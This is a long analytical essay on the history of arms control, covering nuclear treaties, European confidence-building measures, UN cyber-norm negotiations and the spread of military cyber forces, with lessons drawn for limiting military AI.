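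A later test ban shows how an inclusive forum can bypass a single objector. In 1996 India blocked a ban on all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force, because it requires 44 named states to ratify it and several have not. Even so, between 1998 and the NPT review of spring 2026, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020.

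Voting has its own limits. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nine states that have them has joined it.

### The limits that two powers set on themselves

Every treaty that has limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons has been between Washington and Moscow. Limits among several nuclear powers would be "a completely novel case", according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*.

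The first such talks, SALT I, ran from 1969 to 1972. Much of the bargaining took place in a private channel between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador. The talks produced two agreements. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles at roughly what each side had built or was building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend only two sites against missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side used satellites and listening posts to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring.

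The freeze limited the number of launchers but not warheads, and the United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles, so 550 launchers could carry 1,650 warheads without violating the freeze. The Soviet Union followed a few years later and put up to ten on its largest missile. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like.

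The extra warheads also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos and has none left, while the victim still has 500. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. In reality, submarines and bombers would have survived, but this is the shift towards attack that Jervis warned about. It happened inside an agreed limit because adding warheads to missiles did not change the number of launchers.

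The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, did better. If one side could shoot down most of a retaliatory strike, the other would have reason to build more missiles. American officials had already justified multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm the defences around Moscow. The treaty removed that reason for the extra warheads, but the Americans kept them.

Medium-range missiles in Europe are an even clearer case of one side responding to the other. The Soviet Union began deploying a new mobile missile, the SS-20, in the late 1970s. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations dealt with the SS-20. The first arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all their ground-launched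 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Satellites were not enough to check this, so each side also stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

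The INF Treaty fits the deterrence model and the spiral model about equally well. Supporters of a hard line often cite it as a success for firmness, and NATO's missiles did give Moscow something to trade for. But firmness had produced nothing by the time Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and he made most of the concessions.

START, signed in July 1991, capped each side at 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. It provided for data exchanges and a dozen kinds of inspection, and both sides met the limits by the end of 2001. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers.

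The table gives total stockpiles, excluding retired warheads that await dismantling. The 2026 figures come from SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. The earlier American figures are declassified, and the Soviet ones are estimates.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | First Soviet test |
| 1962 | 25,500 | 3,300 | Cuban missile crisis |
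| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,700 | NPT enters into force |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 | Soviet stockpile peaks |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | New START expires |

The US and Soviet nuclear stockpiles together grew by roughly two thirds from 1970 to 1986, despite the NPT and SALT I. By 2026, the combined US and Russian total had fallen 87 percent from its 1986 level.

### Thirty-five states and their exercises

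The closest precedent for inclusive talks between rival blocs is European and deals mostly with tanks and troops. From 1973, thirty-five states met in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, including members of both alliances and countries outside them, such as Finland, Sweden and Yugoslavia. Any state could block a decision. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not legally binding. Among many other things, it committed the states to give 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops, but inviting foreign observers remained voluntary.

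These confidence-building measures were weak. In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise near the Polish border without saying how many troops would take part. The consensus rule also let one small state delay the rest. In 1983, Malta, with about 330,000 people, held up the end of a follow-up meeting for weeks because it wanted more attention paid to the Mediterranean.

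That same meeting agreed to hold new talks in Stockholm, which produced a much stronger document in September 1986. States now had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. Any participant that suspected a breach could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse, and inspectors had to arrive within 36 hours. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Moscow had resisted such inspections since Gromyko's day, but accepted them at Stockholm more than a year before it signed the INF Treaty.

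Having 35 states in the room probably explains only part of this. The neutral states drafted compromises, so neither alliance had to accept the other's proposals, and small countries had an obvious interest in knowing why a neighbour's army was gathering. But the breakthrough came only in August 1986, when Gorbachev sent the head of the Soviet general staff to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. The forum gave him a place to make the concession and probably made it easier to defend at home, but it had not persuaded his predecessors to make it.

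The neutral states joined the talks on announcing military exercises but left NATO and the Warsaw Pact to negotiate weapons cuts between themselves. The two blocs' 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set equal limits on each side's tanks, artillery and aircraft, and led to the destruction of more than 50,000 heavy weapons.

The Stockholm rules grew into a set of agreements called the Vienna Document. In February 2022, Ukraine invoked it to demand that Russia explain the troops around Ukraine's borders. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. Rules of this kind can reassure a government that fears an attack nobody intends. If an attack is coming, they can at most provide a warning, when the other side refuses to explain its troop movements.

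### Two crises

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The American and Soviet governments ended the crisis largely through secret talks. Khrushchev removed the missiles, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Open talks could hardly have produced the agreement on Turkey, because it depended on hiding the trade from Turkey and the rest of NATO.

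The UN still helped. Its acting secretary-general, U Thant, asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American blockade and Kennedy to avoid a clash with them. Khrushchev could therefore hold his ships back at the UN's request instead of on Washington's orders. A forum can give restraint this kind of legitimacy, and the UN did so when escalation was a real possibility.

The Cuban missile crisis had two opposite effects on the arms race. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and the Soviet missile buildup of the later 1960s followed. But the two leaders' letters had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson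 used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the area were going to help the ship. This shows the hotline working as intended. It was a bilateral channel, although diplomats negotiated it on the margins of the eighteen-nation committee.

Nothing similar helped in 1983. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. In November NATO staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A 1990 American intelligence review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. But historians who have worked in Eastern European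 archives find little sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

The most alarming part of Able Archer was an exercise for headquarters staff. The Helsinki rules did not cover it, and the later Stockholm rules would not have either, because both were based on the number of troops in the field. The episode affected Reagan, who recognised the security dilemma without the help of any forum. He wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets seemed so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them.

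### The year both formats stalled

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending the last treaty limits on American and Russian nuclear forces. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, as PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* recounts. American officials judged that Russia had made no large breach, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

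In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. After the treaty lapsed, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty to cover Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China replies that the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. Those two countries hold about 86 percent of the world's warheads, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

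The United States and Russia could both deploy more nuclear weapons quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, beginning within days or weeks, and realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. It could also double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles, though more slowly. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers.

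So far there has been no announced rush to add warheads. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva acknowledged that the United States had not declared any increase, though he said it had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserves (*Гатилов*, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

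A summit of three leaders can produce a text with as little substance as any from a UN conference. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The declaration's main nuclear sentence, that nuclear war must never be fought, repeats what Reagan and Gorbachev said in 1985 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

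The UN conference to review the NPT also failed. Members met in New York from late April to 22 May and, for the third time running, could not agree on a final document. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The United States then tried to save just the section on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

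The five recognised nuclear powers share the blame with Iran and the consensus rule. Flatoff and Kimball report that, despite their quarrels, the five worked together to remove commitments that would have bound them to specific steps. By the fourth revision, the text no longer mentioned a successor to New START, no first use or human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). If Iran had given way, the conference would have adopted a document that required little of the states with nuclear weapons. The treaty itself survived, however. Its members still have the same legal duties, and inspectors can still check the states that let them in.

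Open forums and two-power talks failed in the same year for much the same reason. The governments with the most weapons did not want new limits enough to make concessions for them, and changing the number of countries involved would not have fixed that.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

One reading of this history is that treaties slowed the race. Another is that they wrote down restraint that governments had already chosen.

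The timing of the cuts supports the second reading. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, five years before SALT I. The largest quick cut came outside any treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Gorbachev replied with similar steps eight days later, with no negotiated text or inspections. The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 in 1991 to about 11,000 in 1995, though START did not enter into force until the end of 1994. The Cold War was over, and both governments had more warheads than they could use or afford. Negotiators tended to leave out of agreements any weapon that one side really wanted, as the Americans wanted multiple warheads in 1972.

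The best evidence for the first reading is the ABM Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were both building missile defences when they signed it, and for the next thirty years neither had more than one site. The treaty was not the only restraint, since the American system had survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences and named the American withdrawal as the reason. He had an interest in blaming Washington, and the weapons took many years to appear, but they are what one would expect if the treaty had been restraining their development.

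New START supports a middle position. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States and Russia planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. This did not require either to believe the other was friendly. If the two were in a stag hunt, an agreed limit verified by inspectors was a good way to make each more confident that the other would hold back. A treaty can therefore matter a great deal even if both sides would have been willing to stop at that limit anyway. Albertson (2026) goes further in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* and argues that the next treaty should focus on inspections and shared information and leave out numerical limits.

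The next few years should show how much the treaty restrained the two countries. If both arsenals stay near the old limits without a treaty or inspectors, it probably did less than its supporters believe. A rush to load reserve warheads, with each side pointing to the other, would suggest it did more. China's buildup also matters because, as in Richardson's model, two rivals that are stable together may not be stable with a third. SIPRI puts China's stockpile at 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 410 three years earlier, and no treaty has ever limited it.

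Inclusive talks have a narrower record, but a fairly good one within that scope. They helped keep the number of nuclear states low and made military exercises in Europe less frightening, but no forum open to all states has capped a superpower's arsenal.

### What carries over to software

Much of nuclear arms control rested on counting, and inspectors cannot count AI systems the way they count missiles. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and that no comparable test can yet show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. They also note that private companies lead AI development, so a government that signs a limit cannot simply order its own laboratories to comply, as Kennedy or Khrushchev could.

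Another difference is that negotiators cannot expect military AI to change as slowly as missiles did. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and the START talks took nine, and the missiles under discussion were still recognisably the same at the end.

Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, another thousand warheads add little to its security, so it can safely stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. They mention this difference only briefly, but it may be the one that matters most for a spiral. If each improvement in targeting or planning keeps adding a military advantage, the temptation to build alone stays high, and the blocs are closer to the prisoner's dilemma than the superpowers were by the 1970s.

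The most useful warning comes from SALT I, which limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union then competed by adding warheads to their missiles. An agreement that capped the number of autonomous aircraft would invite a similar result, because each side could keep improving the software in the aircraft it was allowed.

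Measures that govern conduct are easier to transfer from nuclear weapons to AI. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, doubts that intrusive nuclear-style inspection will work for military AI, but recommends borrowing points of contact and incident protocols that help governments tell an accident or malfunction from a deliberate act. The hotline message about the USS Liberty served that purpose for aircraft. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests reviving a Cold War method in which one side takes a small, public step and invites the other to match it. Kennedy did this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and the test ban followed within two months.

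Advance notice could work too. A government could announce an exercise with autonomous aircraft 42 days ahead, and even invite observers, without disclosing any code. The observers would learn how many aircraft there were and where they flew, but not what they might do after a software update the following night.

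## Cyber forces and the first UN talks on them, 1998 to 2017

Governments have argued at the UN about restraining military software since 1998, when hardly any army had a unit for it. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Lavrov (1998) passed on a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, about an arms race in "information weapons". A country would use these to damage another's information and computer systems while protecting its own. Ivanov thought their effects might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. Russia attached a draft resolution to the letter, to ask governments whether they should ban the most dangerous types.

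The revised draft of 2 November, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), dropped the ban and raised only the question of "international principles" that would make networks safer and help fight terrorism and crime. The General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote on 4 December, and a Russian official cited in the PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests* dates an era of Russian initiatives from it.

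Tikk's *Cyber arms control and resilience* traces the proposal partly to Russian wariness of American doctrine on information warfare, as the security dilemma would predict. Michele Markoff, who worked on the talks for the US State Department from the start, gives a less sympathetic account in her chapter of *A Handbook for the Practice of Cyber Diplomacy* (Salvi, Tiirmaa-Klaar and Lewis, 2026). She thinks Moscow wanted controls on a technology in which it could not compete, and went to the UN because it had too little leverage to make Washington negotiate bilaterally. Both accounts may be right, since a state that has fallen behind has good reason to fear the leader's weapons and to want a limit on them.

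The two governments also disagreed about what a treaty would cover. Russia counted information itself as a threat, such as propaganda that might unsettle a population. Tikk-Ringas (2012), in *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication*, records the American objection that this would let governments block any foreign material they found politically disruptive. The United States also said that the law of armed conflict already covered attacks on networks and called a new convention "completely unnecessary".

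A ban also had the main weakness of Gromyko's 1946 plan, because nobody knew how to verify it. A cyber weapon is code on a computer, and Markoff points out that it has no outward sign an observer could look for. But the American position also suited the United States, which had the strongest cyber forces, because existing law restricts how a state uses its weapons but leaves it free to build more.

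### How the expert groups worked

Russia then proposed a Group of Governmental Experts, a small committee that studies a subject for the General Assembly. The UN secretary-general picked 15 states, taking regional balance into account, and each sent an expert. Many of the first experts were technicians or academics, but leading governments later sent experienced negotiators. The group of 2012–13 met for three separate weeks over ten months. A group could issue findings only if every member agreed, and the General Assembly then decided whether to endorse them. These groups were far too small to be inclusive, but the United States, Russia and China were members of all of them, and each could block a report.

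The first group, which met in 2004–05, reached no agreement. Its Russian chairman, Andrey Krutskikh, complained that even with translation the members "spoke different languages". From 2005 to 2008, the United States was the only country to vote against Russia's annual resolution.

A cyberattack on Estonia in 2007 did more to change the American position than nine years of argument had. After Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of traffic disabled government and bank websites there. Markoff, who attributes the attack to Russia, says it persuaded Washington that cyberattacks were a problem for diplomats. In the second group, in 2009–10, the United States proposed that governments affirm existing law and borrow confidence-building measures from the Cold War, such as exchanging papers on military doctrine. To general surprise, the Russian chairman adopted the American paper as his own.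 According to Markoff, the Chinese expert had spent the meetings playing computer games. In the final week, Beijing sent a diplomat who got twelve pages on international law removed, leaving a four-page report.

By the last week of the third group, in June 2013, 14 of the 15 experts, all but China's, had accepted a sentence saying that international law applies to what states do online. President Xi Jinping was about to meet President Obama in California, and somebody remarked to the Chinese negotiator that a lone refusal by a permanent member of the Security Council could become embarrassing front-page news. China then agreed to the sentence. Chinese officials may remember this differently, but if Markoff is right, the fear of looking isolated persuaded China after legal argument had failed, and the outcome owed a good deal to the lucky timing of the presidents' meeting.

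The finding matters most in wartime. It means, for example, that an army may not shut down a hospital's power by hacking, just as it may not bomb the hospital. The group added that governments must not use proxies, such as criminal hackers, to commit unlawful acts. It did not settle in detail how the law applies, including when a cyberattack is serious enough to count as a use of force.

### Eleven norms and a failed report

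During those talks China's expert had asked a good question. If no cyber incident so far amounted to armed force, what rules applied on an ordinary day in peacetime? American government lawyers worked on an answer, and the United States took three proposed norms to the fourth group, which had 20 members. The group accepted them with some edits and added others, making eleven in its report of 2015. The three American proposals were these:

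- A state should not attack critical infrastructure that serves another country's public, such as its power grid.
- It should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who repair networks after an attack, or use its own teams to attack others. Medics in war have a similar status.
- It should respond when another state asks for help against an attack that comes from its territory. A government that helps gives some evidence that it did not order the attack, so this norm could stop a victim from blaming the wrong party.

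All eleven norms are voluntary. The final wording on infrastructure covers only activity that both violates a state's obligations under international law and causes damage or interrupts a service. A military unit can therefore break into a rival's power grid, leave itself a way back in and wait, and its government can say it has respected the norm. The victim cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, which is the kind of ambiguity Jervis warned about.

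On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The same day, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack, and Russia had been a member of the group that wrote the norms.

The fifth group, with 25 members, was meant to explain how international law applied. It broke up in June 2017 over how a victim state may respond. Western members wanted the report to confirm the right of self-defence, which allows a state to use force after an armed attack, and the right to take countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as disabling a server in another country, that a state takes to make that country stop breaking the law. Cuba's expert objected publicly that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations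 and legitimise punishment by any government that claimed to be a victim. Markoff says that China would not accept the reference to self-defence.

Both positions had some merit. Rules that forbid attacks but don't cover responses favour the attacker. But it is often hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack, and a weak country may reasonably fear a rule that lets a stronger one retaliate based only on its own accusation. The deterrence model and the spiral model led to opposite drafts of the same paragraph, and neither draft could be adopted under the consensus rule.

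Markoff regards the collapse as a harmless detour because the 2015 norms still stood. It does seem to have left the texts intact, but within a week of the last meeting, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and did billions of dollars of damage to shipping, drug and food companies. Western governments blamed the Russian military.

### The spread of cyber commands

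Armed forces set up cyber forces much faster than diplomats reached agreement. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing, 2020) covers about 170 countries and counts those whose militaries have a cyber force, meaning an active-duty organisation with the capability and authority to conduct operations on computer networks for strategic purposes.

| Year | States with a cyber force | The UN talks |
|---|---|---|
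| 2000 | 7 | Governments send written comments |
| 2005 | 8 | First group fails |
| 2010 | 25 | Second group agrees on four pages |
| 2015 | 48 | Fourth group adopts eleven norms |
| 2018 | 61 | No new report since the failure of 2017 |

Almost five more states acquired a cyber force each year between 2010 and 2015, the most productive years of the talks. The talks could hardly have prevented this, because none of the norms limits the size or number of these forces.

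It is harder to say whether the states were reacting to one another. US Cyber Command, the best-known force, began operating in 2010. In 2008, malware from an infected USB drive had got into classified American military networks, and Pentagon officials blamed a foreign intelligence service. That intrusion hastened the command's creation, but the United States had run smaller cyber units since the 1990s. In *Preparing for Cyber Conflict*, Pernik (2018) argues that cyber forces have grown step by step over several decades, despite the media's talk of an arms race.

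The geography of cyber forces does not closely match the pattern of rivalries either. In Blessing's data, Western Europe and North America went from two cyber forces in 2000 to 20 in 2018, while the Middle East and North Africa, which has many bitter rivalries, had three. The Netherlands and Denmark, for example, were not arming against each other. Both may have been worried about Russia, but they may also have copied an ally or noticed how much their own forces depended on computers. Some states put their hackers under military intelligence, some under the army and some under a joint command, so the general idea spread but not a single design. The count also rests on public sources, so it would miss a unit that a government kept secret.

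Anthony Craig, a political scientist, looked for a more direct sign of reaction in *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*. Using data on 95 countries over twelve years, he tested whether a country was more likely to create a military cyber unit if it had suffered a cyber incident in the previous three years. Countries created units in 19 of the 194 country-years that followed an incident (9.8 percent) and in 32 of the other 1,041 (3.1 percent). The difference is statistically significant, but most of the new units appeared without a known attack. At the lower rate, the attacked countries would still have created about six units, so attacks could account for at most about 13 of the 51 new units. Even that may be too many, because rich countries with valuable secrets attract more hackers and can also more easily afford a cyber unit.

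Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, accounts for this by including measures of a country's technical resources. Resources made it possible for countries to adopt cyber units, and threats and rivalry made adoption more likely. The study found more cyberattacks between rivals with more cyber capability, which counts against the idea that cyber units deter attacks. This does not prove that the units caused the attacks, since hostility between the rivals could explain both the capability and the attacks.

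### Stuxnet, Iran and the two Koreas

In June 2010 a security company found Stuxnet, software that had been sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. By one estimate it wrecked 984 centrifuges, about a fifth of the total. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel built it.

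Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, used what followed to test whether pairs of states were in an arms race. They asked whether both states in each pair were building up unusually fast, and whether they were doing so in competition with each other. They measured the pace of each buildup by budgets and staff numbers, which they compared where they could with the growth of larger budgets or with other countries. To judge whether the states were competing, they relied on the order of events and on what officials said. The table shows some of their figures alongside the events that came before.

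| State | Buildup | What the rival had done |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Cyber security budget rises from $3.4 million (2013) to $19.8 million (2015) | Stuxnet, found in 2010 |
| United States | Cyber Command's budget rises from $124 million (2010) to $447 million (2014) | Attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks |
| South Korea | A unit of 200 (2010), a call for 1,000 (2012), plans for 5,000 more (2013) | Attacks in 2009, 2011 and 2013 |
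| North Korea | Estimated number of hackers rises twelvefold between 2009 and 2015 | One known operation by the South before 2012 |

Iran's part in the first pair looks like a reaction. In March 2012 its supreme leader created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace, with a national centre under it to defend the country's networks. That August, attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the oil company of an American partner, which Craig and Valeriano interpret as Iran's retaliation for Stuxnet. But Iran also had a domestic reason to expand, because protesters had used the internet to organise against the government in 2009. The new council controls all of the country's internet policy, including censorship, so Iran would probably have spent some of the money even without Stuxnet.

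The best evidence on the American side is a remark by General William Shelton, the head of Air Force Space Command. He said in January 2013 that the events at Natanz had "generated a reaction" by Iran, called the country a force to be reckoned with, and announced plans to add 1,000 cyber staff to his command. Here an official links his own side's buildup to the growing strength of a named rival, which Majeski and Jones could not show with budget figures. But the remark explains only a small part of the American expansion. Cyber Command's budget more than doubled in 2014 while total defence spending fell, but a private report in 2013 had also exposed a Chinese army unit that had been stealing from American companies, so the increase fits a response to China at least as well. Craig and Valeriano accept that other rivals may have mattered more and say that they cannot show causation.

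The figures are unreliable. Iran published a budget of about $20 million, while witnesses told a US congressional committee in 2012 that Iran had invested more than $1 billion. If American planners believed the larger figure, they may have been reacting to a buildup much bigger than the real one.

In Korea, the South mostly reacted to the North. Of 11 known cyber operations between the two states from 2001 to 2011, the North started ten. South Korea created its cyber command after an attack on government and bank websites in 2009, and its defence ministry cited the North as the reason. It announced further expansion after later attacks. Estimates of the size of the North's programme come from defectors and the South Korean press, who may exaggerate. The North accused the South of hacking too, but there is no evidence that its programme grew because of South Korean units, and Craig and Valeriano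 attribute it mainly to aggressive aims. If they are right, South Korea was responding to an aggressor and there was no spiral for talks to stop.

The two pairs provide one fairly good case of mutual reaction and one of one-sided reaction. The researchers chose these pairs because they were already prominent in cyber conflict, so the cases don't show how common such races are.

In both pairs, the clearest trigger was an attack. Strictly speaking, a matching response is a reaction to a rival's buildup, but governments can seldom see a rival's cyber weapons until someone uses them, so an attack may be the first proof that they exist. Norms on conduct therefore matter more for cyber weapons than for tanks or missiles. If attacks drive the other side to arm, an agreement that reduced attacks might slow the buildup without requiring anyone to count weapons.

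The 2015 norms had little chance of doing so for these pairs, because neither Iran nor North Korea ever had a seat in the expert groups. The United States sat in every group and South Korea in most. The absence of Iran and North Korea is a valid argument for wider membership, which Russia used in 2018 when it called for a cyber forum open to every state.

Markoff suggests that the norms and the affirmed law may have had some indirect influence, because no cyberattack by one state on another has yet crossed the threshold of a use of force. She admits that nobody can measure this influence. Stuxnet is hard to reconcile with her claim because it physically destroyed equipment. The Tallinn Manual, a NATO-sponsored study of the law of cyber conflict, reports that its legal experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force. Attacks had also mostly stayed below that threshold before there were any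 norms, so the talks can explain little of the pattern.

### The pledge of 2015

The cyber deal most clearly followed by a change in behaviour was made outside the UN, between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or knowingly help others to do it. The promise did not cover spying for military or political reasons. The United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so nearly all of the restraint would have to come from China.

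The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups of hackers that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 on networks in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers quoted in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) thought China seemed to be keeping its word.

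The dates make this less impressive as a success for the pledge. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, but by then the numbers had been falling for months. Its analysts therefore treated the agreement as one event among several:

- **Exposure.** In early 2013 FireEye's own investigators and others published detailed evidence against Chinese military hackers. Some groups changed their tools afterwards, so part of the decline may be hacking that nobody detected.
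- **Indictments.** On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with commercial cyber espionage, the first such charges against officials of a foreign state.
- **Threats of sanctions.** Obama authorised sanctions for serious hacking in April 2015. A week before Xi arrived, he said that the United States was preparing measures that would put significant strain on relations.
- **Reform in China.** Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use the army's computers for private business.

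The indictments best fit the start of the decline, though the timing could be a coincidence. The length of the decline is more consistent with reform, since a reorganisation takes years. The pledge may still have mattered, because a mutual promise let Xi avoid sanctions without admitting that China had stolen commercial secrets, which it had always denied. U Thant's appeal had similarly let Khrushchev hold back his ships. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sanctions lowered the reward for cheating, and the agreement made clear what each side would count as cheating. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and India, endorsed the same rule, turning a bilateral agreement into a norm with wider backing.

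Commercial theft had fallen, but the pledge did not slow China's buildup for cyber war. In a defence paper of May 2015, China had promised to speed up the development of a cyber force. On 31 December, three months after the pledge, it put its military cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force with the same standing as other branches.

The theft also resumed. In late 2017 the United States charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies, including Siemens, in a campaign that lasted until May of that year. In December 2018 it charged two more men with breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and American and British officials accused China of violating its commitments. The officers charged in 2014 had belonged to the army, but prosecutors linked the men charged in 2018 to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service,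 which suggests that some of the hacking had moved from the army to the ministry.

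## A cyber forum open to every state, 2018 to 2026, and whether cyberattacks escalate

In December 2018 the UN General Assembly created two groups with almost the same job. Russia proposed a working group on cyber security that any UN member could join, and the Assembly approved it by 119 votes to 46. The United States proposed another small expert group, the sixth in a series that had broken down the year before. The Assembly approved that one by 138 votes to 12, so at least 64 governments voted for both.

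Each sponsor had picked the format that suited it. Russia could expect more support for a treaty among 193 states than among 25 experts, and the United States did not want the 2015 norms reopened. But Russia's proposal also answered the fair complaint that only twenty governments had written the rules all the others were supposed to follow.

### Two tracks become one

The open group finished first, in March 2021, with a report that no state blocked. Its Swiss chairman put what every state could accept into the report and moved most of the rest into a separate summary that no state had to endorse. The expert group agreed on its report in May. *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, published by interface, notes that this second report added guidance on how states should carry out each of the eleven norms. The norms hardly changed, but they now had the backing of a negotiation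 open to every state.

That October the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports and supported continuing the work in a single group. Russia invaded Ukraine four months later.

The General Assembly had set up the single group, a second open one, in 2020, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes*. The group kept meeting throughout the war and adopted a progress report by consensus in each of its first three years. It also agreed on eight confidence-building measures. The best known is a directory of contact points, the diplomats and technical staff whom another government can reach after a cyber incident.

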